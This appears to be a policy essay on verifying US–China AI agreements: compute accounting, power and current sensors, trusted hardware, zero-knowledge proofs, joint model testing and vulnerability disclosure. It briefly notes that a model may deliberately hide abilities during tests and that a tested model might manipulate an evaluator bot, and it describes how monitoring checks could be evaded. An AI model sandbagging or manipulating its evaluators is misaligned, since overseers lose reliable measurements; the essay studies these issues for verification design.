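A 2023 US executive order temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single multiplications or additions). Governments still have to rely on developers' own reports of such figures because, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), there is no technical way to verify training.

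*Compute accounting* is a proposed alternative. The prover explains what its chips did, the verifier checks the explanation, and they work out whether the unexplained chip time would have been enough to break the rule.

The verifier first has to know how many chips there are. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of them. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, chips could exchange timed signals with servers around the world to show roughly where they are. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Either method could miss undeclared chips. If hundreds of thousands of smuggled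 chips have reached China, as Epoch AI estimates, the first count would probably be too low.

The prover then declares each job, including which chips it used, when it ran, and which program, model and data it involved. At the time of each job, the prover also gives the verifier a *hash* of the record, a short string of characters calculated from its contents, so that it can't later adjust the record to suit the inspectors' questions. Any change to the record would produce a different hash, but the verifier can't work out the contents from the hash. The prover keeps the record and must produce it unchanged if the verifier asks for it.

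*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a cluster. Taps on the network cables would copy the traffic so that the verifier could check declarations against it later. The design is still schematic and deliberately leaves open which jobs an agreement should allow.

Next, the verifier repeats some of the declared jobs. If the prover told the truth, the results should match. Until recently, a cheat could have blamed a mismatch on chance, because AI chips do many low-precision sums in parallel and the same model can give slightly different outputs on different machines. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting language models' outputs exactly on four types of Nvidia chip. The verifier needs to know certain settings, but the check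 then becomes pass or fail. These results apply to running models, which is what matters for capability tests, but not to training them.

Re-running a random sample of declared computing jobs works well when many of the declarations are false, but poorly when only a few are. In an invented example, if 1% of declared jobs are false, re-running 300 will expose at least one of them about 95% of the time. If there is one false job among 100,000, re-running 300 will find it only 0.3% of the time. Random checks are therefore better at catching a very large hidden training run, which would require false declarations about many chips for months, than a hidden dangerous test, which might require only one false declaration.

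Re-running the prover's calculations requires its weights and data. The prover won't send these to a rival's computers, and the verifier has no reason to believe results from the prover's computers. They would need a data centre that both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Such a data centre is nevertheless one of the two main parts of the scheme that Harack and colleagues propose. The other is special verification hardware in ordinary data centres. A working paper of June 2026, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, suggests repeating the calculations on several different kinds of system, so that the result does not depend on a single system that somebody may have compromised. It also proposes wiping chips' memory as a defence against evasion and leaks.

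Finally, the verifier subtracts the explained chip-hours from the total, where a chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The hard part is confirming that chips were idle when the prover says they were, and that a declared job did not share its chips with a hidden one.

Every calculation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured a 25-fold range on the A100, an older Nvidia chip, mostly depending on the number format. A verifier with only a power meter therefore cannot tell whether a chip performed a few energy-intensive operations or many that each used little energy.

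The researchers calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a meter could fail to rule out. With the meter alone, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. If the verifier could also re-run the declared jobs, and the prover accepted every other restriction the researchers considered, it fell to 5.9%. A cheat might not be able to reach these upper limits. But they come from tests on single chips in a laboratory, so they may not hold for a whole data centre.

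### A fine-tuning run far below the limit

Whether 5.9% is good enough depends on what the verifier is looking for. Researchers estimate the computation needed for training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*Parameters* is another word for weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion active parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes

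6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations

or about one part in 17,000 of a 10²⁶ threshold.

The table compares this with what 10,000 A100s could do in 30 days at their published peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Work | Operations | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Everything 10,000 A100s could do in 30 days | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | about 1/12 |
| The 5.9% that the best power check could miss | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 1/210 |
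| One fine-tuning run | 6 × 10²¹ | about 1/17,000 |

A cheat who used only the unexplained 5.9% of computing time would need more than 17 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the accounting works well for the limit it was designed to enforce. But that time would also allow about 80 fine-tuning runs a month.

Offensive specialisation may need even less computing power. Researchers fine-tuned models on only 486 transcripts from old capture-the-flag exercises, which would total a billion tokens only if each averaged about two million. A state can also make a model better at attacks without training it, by giving it a better harness or, as Daley notes of reasoning models, more computation while it works on a problem.

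Negotiators could lower the threshold to 10²¹, which would cover the fine-tuning run in the example. But that would also cover much ordinary commercial work, and verifiers would have to watch much smaller clusters, because 1,000 A100s at peak speed could finish the run in under six hours. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds a similar difficulty with AI research, which needs relatively few chips and seems harder to detect than the activities that earlier treaties restricted. It therefore suggests, among other measures, secure channels for staff to report a secret project.

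### Tools for checking private work

Verifiers might use one of four tools to learn more about individual jobs. All four are meant to protect the prover's secrets, but they use different information and give different kinds of answer.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | An approved program, with the prover's model and data | The program's result and a signed statement of which program ran |
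| Added security hardware | All traffic to and from an AI chip | A signed claim, such as "total below the limit"; it can also block forbidden work |
| Workload classification | Physical measurements, such as electric current | A label such as "training", or an alarm |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A calculation on private data, which stay with the prover | Mathematical proof of one statement about the calculation |

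A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data even from the chip's owner. Before running a program, the chip calculates the program's hash and signs that hash with a built-in key. The verifier can then confirm that the program is the one both sides agreed on.

Nvidia's H100 chips already have this feature, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that it needs more research before governments could rely on it for AI. When the paper appeared in April, existing versions did not support jobs spread over several chips, and large training runs use hundreds or thousands. This limit also affects capability tests, because the biggest models don't fit on one chip.

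The party under inspection owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. China would also have to trust an American chip company, or the United States a Chinese one.

Even a perfectly secure environment provides evidence only about what the prover runs in it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that a certificate means one particular audit produced certain results, "not 'no audit ever failed.'" A prover could run several audits and show only the best, so the verifier has to specify in advance which audits it wants.

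*Added security hardware* could reduce the need to trust chip makers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The processor's design would be public, so both sides could examine it. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip. The processors could combine their records to show that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure.

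In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the device in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to be less secure and handle only simple rules. The device could require a software update every few months and stop the chip if it did not get one. Governments would probably worry about who controlled the updates, since a rival with some control over them might be able to switch off their data centres.

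*Workload classification* requires less cooperation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. Software trained on recordings of the chip's current while it was idle or running a language model then flagged anything that looked different. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

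This is an impressive result for a sensor that never accesses the prover's data. But Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times smaller than the one in the fine-tuning example. The trial also left out disguised light fine-tuning, which an earlier classifier detected only 43% of the time, despite being right 98% of the time in ordinary conditions. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the sensor could catch the low-compute specialisation that a rival would most want to detect.

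An alarm in Kimpson's system meant only that the chip was doing something undeclared. The score could not distinguish training from other work, let alone training for attack from training for defence. The method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work. If an operator ran training during the recordings, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

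A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The prover commits to a model or data set, then produces a proof that the verifier can check mathematically. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that an output came from a particular model, that every training step used the declared data and weights, or that the training as a whole had some property. Among training proofs, those for fine-tuning are the easiest to start with, because some fine-tuning methods change only a small part added to the model.

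The main obstacle has been the amount of computing such proofs require. In June 2025 Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that proofs for AI took so much computing that only fairly narrow uses were practical. Peigné and colleagues argued a year later that proofs for the largest pre-training runs could add less than 10% to the work of training, roughly 100,000 times less than the usual estimate. They think a system could be ready in about three years, but it is still a blueprint with 13 open problems.

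Even a proof that took less computation would cover only the calculations that the prover chose to submit, so the verifier would need compute accounting to look for the rest. Some proofs also have weaknesses. Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass a proof about running a model with little computation.

### How soon it could work

Estimates of when states could use these methods differ mainly because they assume different amounts of access. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Most of the technical methods they described were years from being ready, but they expected physical inspections could often replace them if governments had enough political will.

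Harack and colleagues assume that states will use AI for military and intelligence work and will want to keep that work secret. They conclude that nobody can verify rules about computation in data centres today, but that states could after about five years of serious effort.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. States could use whistleblowers and interviews soonest, since these need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

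None of these estimates is really about capability testing, which can take very few chips. The personnel methods may also be weaker for testing, because a small team has fewer potential whistleblowers.

By 2026, engineers had begun to build some of the simpler systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own pilot, which uses network taps and repeated calculations to check the work of a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting this work, so the independent red team's results should be a better guide to how well the methods work against an opponent.

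### Rules closer to purpose

No tool described here detects intent, but some could check rules that are more closely tied to intent than a limit on computation is. A requirement to isolate test systems seems the easiest to verify. Inspectors could trace the cables leaving the machines that test models without safeguards, and a network tap would record any data that crossed them, so inspectors would not need to understand the test. A tap would have shown traffic leaving a supposedly closed system during the attack on Hugging Face, and also when a configuration error connected one of Irregular's tests to the internet.

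Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can answer users' questions but can't take part efficiently in a larger training run. An exploit is a small file and would fit easily through such a connection, so blocking it would require isolating the chips completely. Even then, an employee could carry the results out of the building, and the testers could still rehearse an attack inside it.

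A ban on named training data would be harder to check. Suppose two states agreed not to train models on a certain collection of working exploits. The prover could commit to its training data, and the verifier could use re-runs or a zero-knowledge proof to confirm that the model was trained on that data. A program in a trusted execution environment could then search the data for the banned exploits and report only whether it found any. It would have to compare content as well as hashes, because a lightly edited copy has a different hash.

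A list of permitted data would be stricter, since any unlisted file would be a breach. Amodo gives a similar example, a claim that training follows agreed code and data. Reinforcement learning complicates this, because the model produces its own training examples by attempting tasks. The rule would have to cover the tasks and the program that scores them, and an evaluator may already have both for innocent reasons.

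Some questions about purpose require reading code instead of comparing files. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor inside a trusted execution environment with the inspected party's private files. The auditor would inspect the files to answer the verifier's questions and sign its answers. A verifier could ask whether a laboratory's test software contains the address of any network outside an agreed list. This would reveal more about the purpose of the testing than counting chips, but the signature would not guarantee that the auditor's answer was true.

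The system limits the number of questions so that the verifier can't reconstruct the code from the answers. *Agentic Witnessing* puts the maximum leak at about 80 bits per session, or ten typed characters. That is tiny compared with a program, but it could be enough to reveal a password.

### What the answers give away

Daley cites recent work that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks of this kind in six bounded verification tasks. The goal is *minimal disclosure*, in which the prover establishes one fact while revealing as little else as possible.

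The six tasks show that engineers can measure what a particular check reveals and try to reduce it, rather than rely on a general promise of confidentiality. According to Daley, however, the work does not establish that this would succeed across a whole verification system facing a hostile state. In a real agreement, the verifier could ask questions for years, and its intelligence agencies could combine the answers with satellite images, hiring records and equipment purchases. No safeguard in the agreed system could prevent them from doing so.

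Daley also recommends limiting how long the verifier may keep what it receives. The prover would find this limit hard to enforce, so when deciding which records to hand over, it would have to consider what the verifier might infer from them ten years later with a much better AI model.

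## Testing a rival's model directly

A verifier could also test the rival's model itself, and it needs no permission if the model's weights are public. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and by 8 July the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had reported on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Britain's AISI also tested GLM-5.2, and CAISI's result is consistent with AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. CAISI estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, trailed by about eight months overall.

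These tests showed the US government what anyone could do with the downloaded models, but nothing about unreleased Chinese models or how Chinese agencies were using the released ones. A verifier needs the other state's cooperation to test a closed model.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for testing a rival's model directly. The model tested has to be the one the prover actually uses. The test should not reveal either side's secrets, mainly the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. It also has to measure the ability that matters.

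A trusted execution environment, the protected part of a chip, could in principle meet the conditions on identity and secrecy. The chip would run an agreed test on weights the verifier never saw, then sign a hash of the weights and code. When the prover later deployed the model, the chip running it would sign another hash, and matching hashes would show that it was the model tested. Scher and Thiergart consider this nearly solved in theory, but the doubts about the security of existing chips apply here too.

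Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a laboratory that updated its model every week would have to repeat the test every week. Scher and Thiergart note that companies often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest a secure record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But a rival may fear even a slight change, since a little fine-tuning can make a model better at attacks.

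Nor does a matching hash rule out a second, stronger model elsewhere. Intelligence agencies might notice one if it had visible economic or military effects. Scher and Thiergart warn, however, that two important uses of advanced AI may be hard to detect, and one of them is cyber operations. (The other is AI development.)

As a simpler check, inspectors could watch the laboratory's own staff run the test, or the verifier could repeat it on the public version of the model after release and compare scores. Repeating the test needs no special chips, but it would not cover a version that only an intelligence agency used.

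### Who checks the checker

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of closed models has to protect both the developer and the evaluator. This would be especially awkward between rivals. If the prover could read the questions in advance, it could prepare the model for them, but otherwise it would be letting a rival run secret material on its most valuable model. That material might be designed to extract information about the weights. It might also include a real task, such as breaking into a product that the prover's government uses, so that the verifier could learn from the score alone whether the attack was possible.

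The two states could reduce the risk by examining the program together and keeping only the questions secret. They could also check the questions by random selection, as inspectors do when they choose between identical copies of a nuclear information barrier. For example, the verifier could write 200 questions and give the prover a hash of each, so that the prover could detect any later changes. The prover would pick 20 at random to read, and the test would use the other 180. If ten of the 200 were improper, the prover would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. If only one was improper, the chance would be one in ten. The 20 opened questions might reveal which attacks the verifier knew about, and the verifier would have to replace them.

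Asking a model questions may not be enough to test it well, because evaluators sometimes need to fine-tune it or study its internal workings. This deeper access makes it easier to copy the model or tamper with it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rivals might jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that would do all this work and report only the result. But both states would need to trust that the bot was competent, that the model under test couldn't manipulate it, and that the other side had not hidden anything in it. Testing the bot would raise many of the same problems as testing the original model.

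### Joint tests among friendly governments

A perfectly secure test must still measure the right thing, which even governments that trust one another have found difficult. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network that works on testing methods. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States; China is not a member.

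*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) covers a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and every other member except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a larger exercise on AI agents, which the same nine members ran in July 2025. The United States was again absent, although the testers used CAISI's version of one of the tests.

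One half of the July exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Two models acted as agents with simulated tools, while two others graded their behaviour and human graders checked the results. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. In one task, the AI graders classed a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were usually more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin. American and Chinese testers who relied on an AI grader would therefore have to check it separately in each language.

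The other half covered cybersecurity. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly released models, which the report calls E and F, on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of the tasks in Intercode, the easier set, and Model F solved about 57%. On Cybench, the harder set, they solved about 10% and 8%. The choice of test affected the results more than any other factor the researchers studied.

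Some failures were the testers' fault. One Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the transcripts found signs of missing files, broken connections or similar faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, so nobody knows how many of these attempts would have succeeded without the faults. If all of them had succeeded, Model E would have scored roughly 72% and Model F 74%, which would reverse their order.

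Scores also depended on the models' settings. When the testers raised the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed much less. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models. This error does little harm between friendly governments, but a hostile one might suspect it was deliberate.

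The exercise does not show how closely the institutes would have agreed if they had worked separately. They started from a common set-up, each varied different settings, and they shared the analysis, because their aim was to improve the methods rather than rank the models.

In July 2026 the network, NAAIMES, completed its first guidance on good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Members have also worked in smaller groups. Singapore and South Korea, for example, jointly tested whether agents could complete routine work without leaking data. The test appears alongside Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

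### What a score implies

A high score shows that a model has an ability but not why the tester measured it, since defenders need to measure that ability as much as attackers do. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy would look the same whether the tester was a bank's security team or an agency planning to steal from the bank.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. The model or its developer may also deliberately hide abilities during a test, and Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems.

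Small tests add statistical uncertainty. CAISI gave a wider margin of error for the cyber ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, because the estimate came from a single set of 41 tasks. If a model failed 41 similar tasks in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would need about 14 attempts on average for one success. If each attempt cost as much as a typical Zero Energy run, the total would be about $2,400, which any government could afford.

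Comparing a model's scores on different tasks may reveal a little about how its developer trained it. Xiaomi's models, for example, were much better at triggering flaws, which their security training rewarded, than at writing exploits. If a rival's model were unusually good at attacking one type of power-grid controller, a verifier could reasonably suspect special training. But to check whether the model could attack the verifier's own grid, the verifier would have to build a realistic copy of that grid and have the model attack it, perhaps on the rival's premises. Even then, the rival could say that it used the same controllers at home and wanted to protect them.

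Neither high nor low scores reveal intent. Scher and Thiergart add that current tests can't reliably measure a model's *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Tests show even less about the intentions of the government that owns the model.

A test can, however, expose a false declaration. Suppose a state declares that its model succeeds at a certain kind of attack 10% of the time, and the verifier sees it succeed in 8 of 20 attempts. If the declaration were true and the attempts were independent, eight or more successes would occur in fewer than 1 in 2,000 such tests. The gap might still have an innocent explanation, such as the verifier using better prompts or tools. The two sides would also need to use the same test, because Model E's developer could honestly have declared a score of 10% on Cybench while a verifier using Intercode found 68%. If the two sides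 agreed on the test, prompts and tools in advance, a large gap would give the verifier good reason to demand an explanation.

The check is much weaker when the verifier finds less ability than the state declared, because the verifier may just be worse at testing.

### What rivals can safely share

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compare four kinds of joint work by whether each would advance dangerous abilities generally, help one rival catch up with another, expose secrets or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

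| Area | Example of joint work | A danger between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much compute a training run used | One side plants a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | A state steers the rules to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or computers | Someone uses the shared computers for harmful work |
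| Evaluations | Testing what models can do | The tests help a rival build or improve a dangerous model |

They think verification methods and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise rivals to avoid the harder areas altogether. To guard against hidden flaws in verification tools, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

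Tests for weapons-related abilities are among the riskier things to share, partly because the techniques used to draw out a model's abilities can also improve models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which evaluators found useful and developers later built into some models' standing instructions. A state trying to build a model that could help make a pathogen could also use a rival's test as a target and measure its progress against it, much as Xiaomi used an automatic check to train its models.

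The tests can also reveal national secrets. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's networks, researchers may need to know how those networks are built and where they are weak. Joint testing gives foreign staff privileged access to models and equipment, which they could sabotage. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content carries much less risk, but the results would do little to reassure a government worried about cyberattacks.

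### Methods, results or models

Sharing methods carries the least risk for a state. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for *permissive action links*, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Advice on recording settings, finding broken tasks or reporting errors is similarly safe to share, and the network has already published some. Such advice would make American and Chinese scores easier to compare, but neither country would learn from it what the other was testing.

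Sharing results reveals more, but Scher and Thiergart say that self-reported scores alone give very little confidence. Institutes also withhold much of what a rival would need to check those scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends publishing a test's purpose, methods, settings and margins of error, but keeping back details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests because even publishing results could draw attention to ways of causing harm. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should withhold some kinds of information even from the rest of their own network, in which case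 a rival would presumably get less.

Published results would be more credible if the other state could check a few of them. Each government could declare its main models' scores on an agreed test, then let the other choose one model to retest in a protected environment. A state that understated its models' abilities would run some risk of being caught, and the verifier would not need access to every model.

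Rival states would learn most about what each other's models can do by testing them fully, and at least one Chinese scholar favours something close to this. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) complains that American institutions set most of the standards for judging American models and that access to those models follows political alliances. Dong wants Chinese, American and other scientists to decide together what to test, and to repeat the tests continuously without exposing the weights. Dong also proposes tamper-proof records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. These records would be better evidence of purpose than a score, but they would also contain more secrets.

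Even close allies have had trouble getting access. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers because it wanted to secure American systems first. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the White House had reversed the decision by 11 October. If Washington hesitated to give Britain early access, it is unlikely to give it to China unless China grants comparable access to its own models.

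## Testing bodies, disclosure of findings and government talks

A rival can learn something about the purpose of a state's testing from who employs the testers, who sees their findings and how soon the public sees them, but it can learn little from the test scores.

### Who does the testing

In the United States, CAISI does most government testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that works mostly on measurement standards. In November 2024, however, under its earlier name, CAISI set up a task force on national-security testing whose members included the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). CAISI also publishes estimates of how well Chinese models attack computers, which officials in Beijing can read.

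Britain's AI Security Institute publishes more about its work, including its mistakes. It too has partners outside the civilian government. When ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, they announced that it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which runs Porton Down.

China divides the work among several bodies. Its regulators require companies to register and test models (Sheehan, 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*). The early rules mainly aimed to control what AI systems put online. Universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025, partly to deal with foreign institutes. A foreign analyst would worry more about the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which tests the security of computer products and runs a national database of software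 flaws. The security company Recorded Future and other Western researchers identify it as a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The minister, Chen Yixin, complained in September about what American models could do.

All three countries therefore have some connection between their testers and their intelligence agencies. There is a legitimate reason for this, since the agencies know how real attackers behave. The connection is more worrying when findings flow only one way.

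### Thirty days before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework under which companies give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that one exists in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the administration was responding to a hacking incident linked to China.

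Early access can help a government protect its country if the model can find flaws that nobody has noticed. The government can use the 30 days to look for these flaws in hospitals, power companies and its own networks, and have them repaired before criminals can use the model.

An intelligence agency could use the same month to search foreign systems for flaws while their owners had no access to the model. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace on Zero Energy, one copy running continuously could make about 46 break-in attempts in 30 days, and a government could run more than one copy. The advantage would be largest on the first day and would shrink as others got the model and found the same flaws.

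A rival therefore can infer little about the purpose of access from its length. It would want to know which agencies get the model and what they do with the flaws they find, but the American government has not provided those details. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The NSA's reported use of Mythos for offensive operations makes it easier to believe that the access serves offensive purposes, though it does not show that the agency got the model through the framework.

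Chinese criticism has so far been mostly about exclusion. Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect some companies and make export controls look respectable. Dong writes that when officials use the vocabulary of a real danger to shut out a competitor, outsiders have trouble telling whether the purpose is safety or exclusion. Dong was writing about Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to selected institutions first. Dodge and Hochberg, two American opponents of arms control, have described the same decision in similar terms. Their *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) calls the institutions "a privileged class of defenders" and argues that the release plan merely delayed the spread of an offensive ability.

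The government could address some of a rival's doubts without revealing any test. It could promise that its agencies will tell software makers about every flaw they find using a pre-release model before that model is released to the public, and publish the number of flaws reported. A rival could not confirm the total, but software makers in many countries would know whether they had received any reports.

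### How Washington decides what to disclose

The US government already has a procedure for this, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. Its charter, which the White House published in November 2017, applies when an agency finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known.

The agency sends the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either telling the software's maker or keeping the flaw secret. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one working day, and they have five more to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and agree with the recommendation. If they disagree, their experts try to settle it. If the experts can't, the case goes to a board of officials from ten departments and agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security, the CIA and Commerce. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, how useful it is for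 spying, and what would happen to American companies if the secret came out. It can decide by a majority vote. If the decision is to disclose the flaw, the maker should normally hear within seven working days. The board reviews flaws that are kept secret every year.

This gives defenders real influence, and CAISI's parent department is represented. But the charter allows exceptions where the government has promised a partner or supplier to keep a flaw secret, so an agency that buys an exploit under such a contract may be unable to disclose it.

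There is little evidence on outcomes. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. An official report on the 2023 budget year counted 39 disclosures, including ten flaws that the government had kept in earlier years and then reconsidered. The report did not give the number still held. A rival most needs that number to update its beliefs, because the significance of 39 disclosures depends on whether the government still holds five flaws or 500.

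One retained flaw became famous. The NSA had an exploit called EternalBlue for Microsoft Windows and, according to the Washington Post, used it for more than five years. The agency told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a repair in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May criminals or spies used it in WannaCry, an attack that locked computers in about 150 countries. (Washington later blamed North Korea.)

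AI will strain the process even if everyone involved is honest. Dodge and Hochberg recall Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, the oldest dating back 27 years. If an agency brought the board 2,000 flaws and the members spent ten minutes on each, they would need more than eight working weeks. They would have to adopt a default of either disclosing or withholding flaws, and their choice would be better evidence of American intentions than any speech. Flaws that a company finds by itself don't go through the process.

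### How Beijing learns of a flaw

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers need official agreement to publish a flaw before a repair is available, and may not share it with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

The ministry made an early example of Alibaba by suspending its cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly reported a serious software flaw to the government. One of the company's engineers had found the flaw in November 2021 in Log4j, a free logging program used in an enormous number of systems, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Most security researchers would consider that the proper thing to do.

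A government that hears about a flaw within 48 hours can warn hospitals and banks, or attack someone, before a repair exists. Whether China warns or attacks depends on who sees the reports. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reports from the industry ministry to bodies that work with the Ministry of State Security. They also found that about 150 security companies had agreed to supply the Ministry of State Security's database with a combined total of nearly 2,000 flaws a year.

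Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the new rule had probably contributed. The timing fits that explanation, but Chinese hackers were also becoming more skilled, and Microsoft could not observe what happened inside the ministry.

In 2017, Recorded Future compared the Chinese vulnerability database with the American one and found that the Chinese one usually published flaws sooner, but took unusually long to publish some serious ones that Chinese hackers were exploiting. When the company checked again in 2018, someone had changed the original publication dates of 267 of the slowest entries, which erased the delay. This looks much more like an attempt to hide a practice than a clerical correction.

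Neither the United States nor China tells outsiders how many flaws it keeps secret. The United States has at least published a procedure in which someone has to argue for disclosure. China has not published an equivalent for flaws its own agencies discover, if it has one. A Chinese analyst might fairly reply that a published procedure did not stop the NSA from keeping EternalBlue secret.

### Practices a rival could check

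States could agree on conduct that makes defensive testing easier to recognise. The simplest proposal is to keep testers apart from the people who carry out attacks. Inspectors could compare staff lists, check whether the two groups share a building, and tap any cable between their networks. They could also examine who sets the testers' tasks, since an operations unit that chooses the targets could direct the testing toward its own needs with little need to receive a report.

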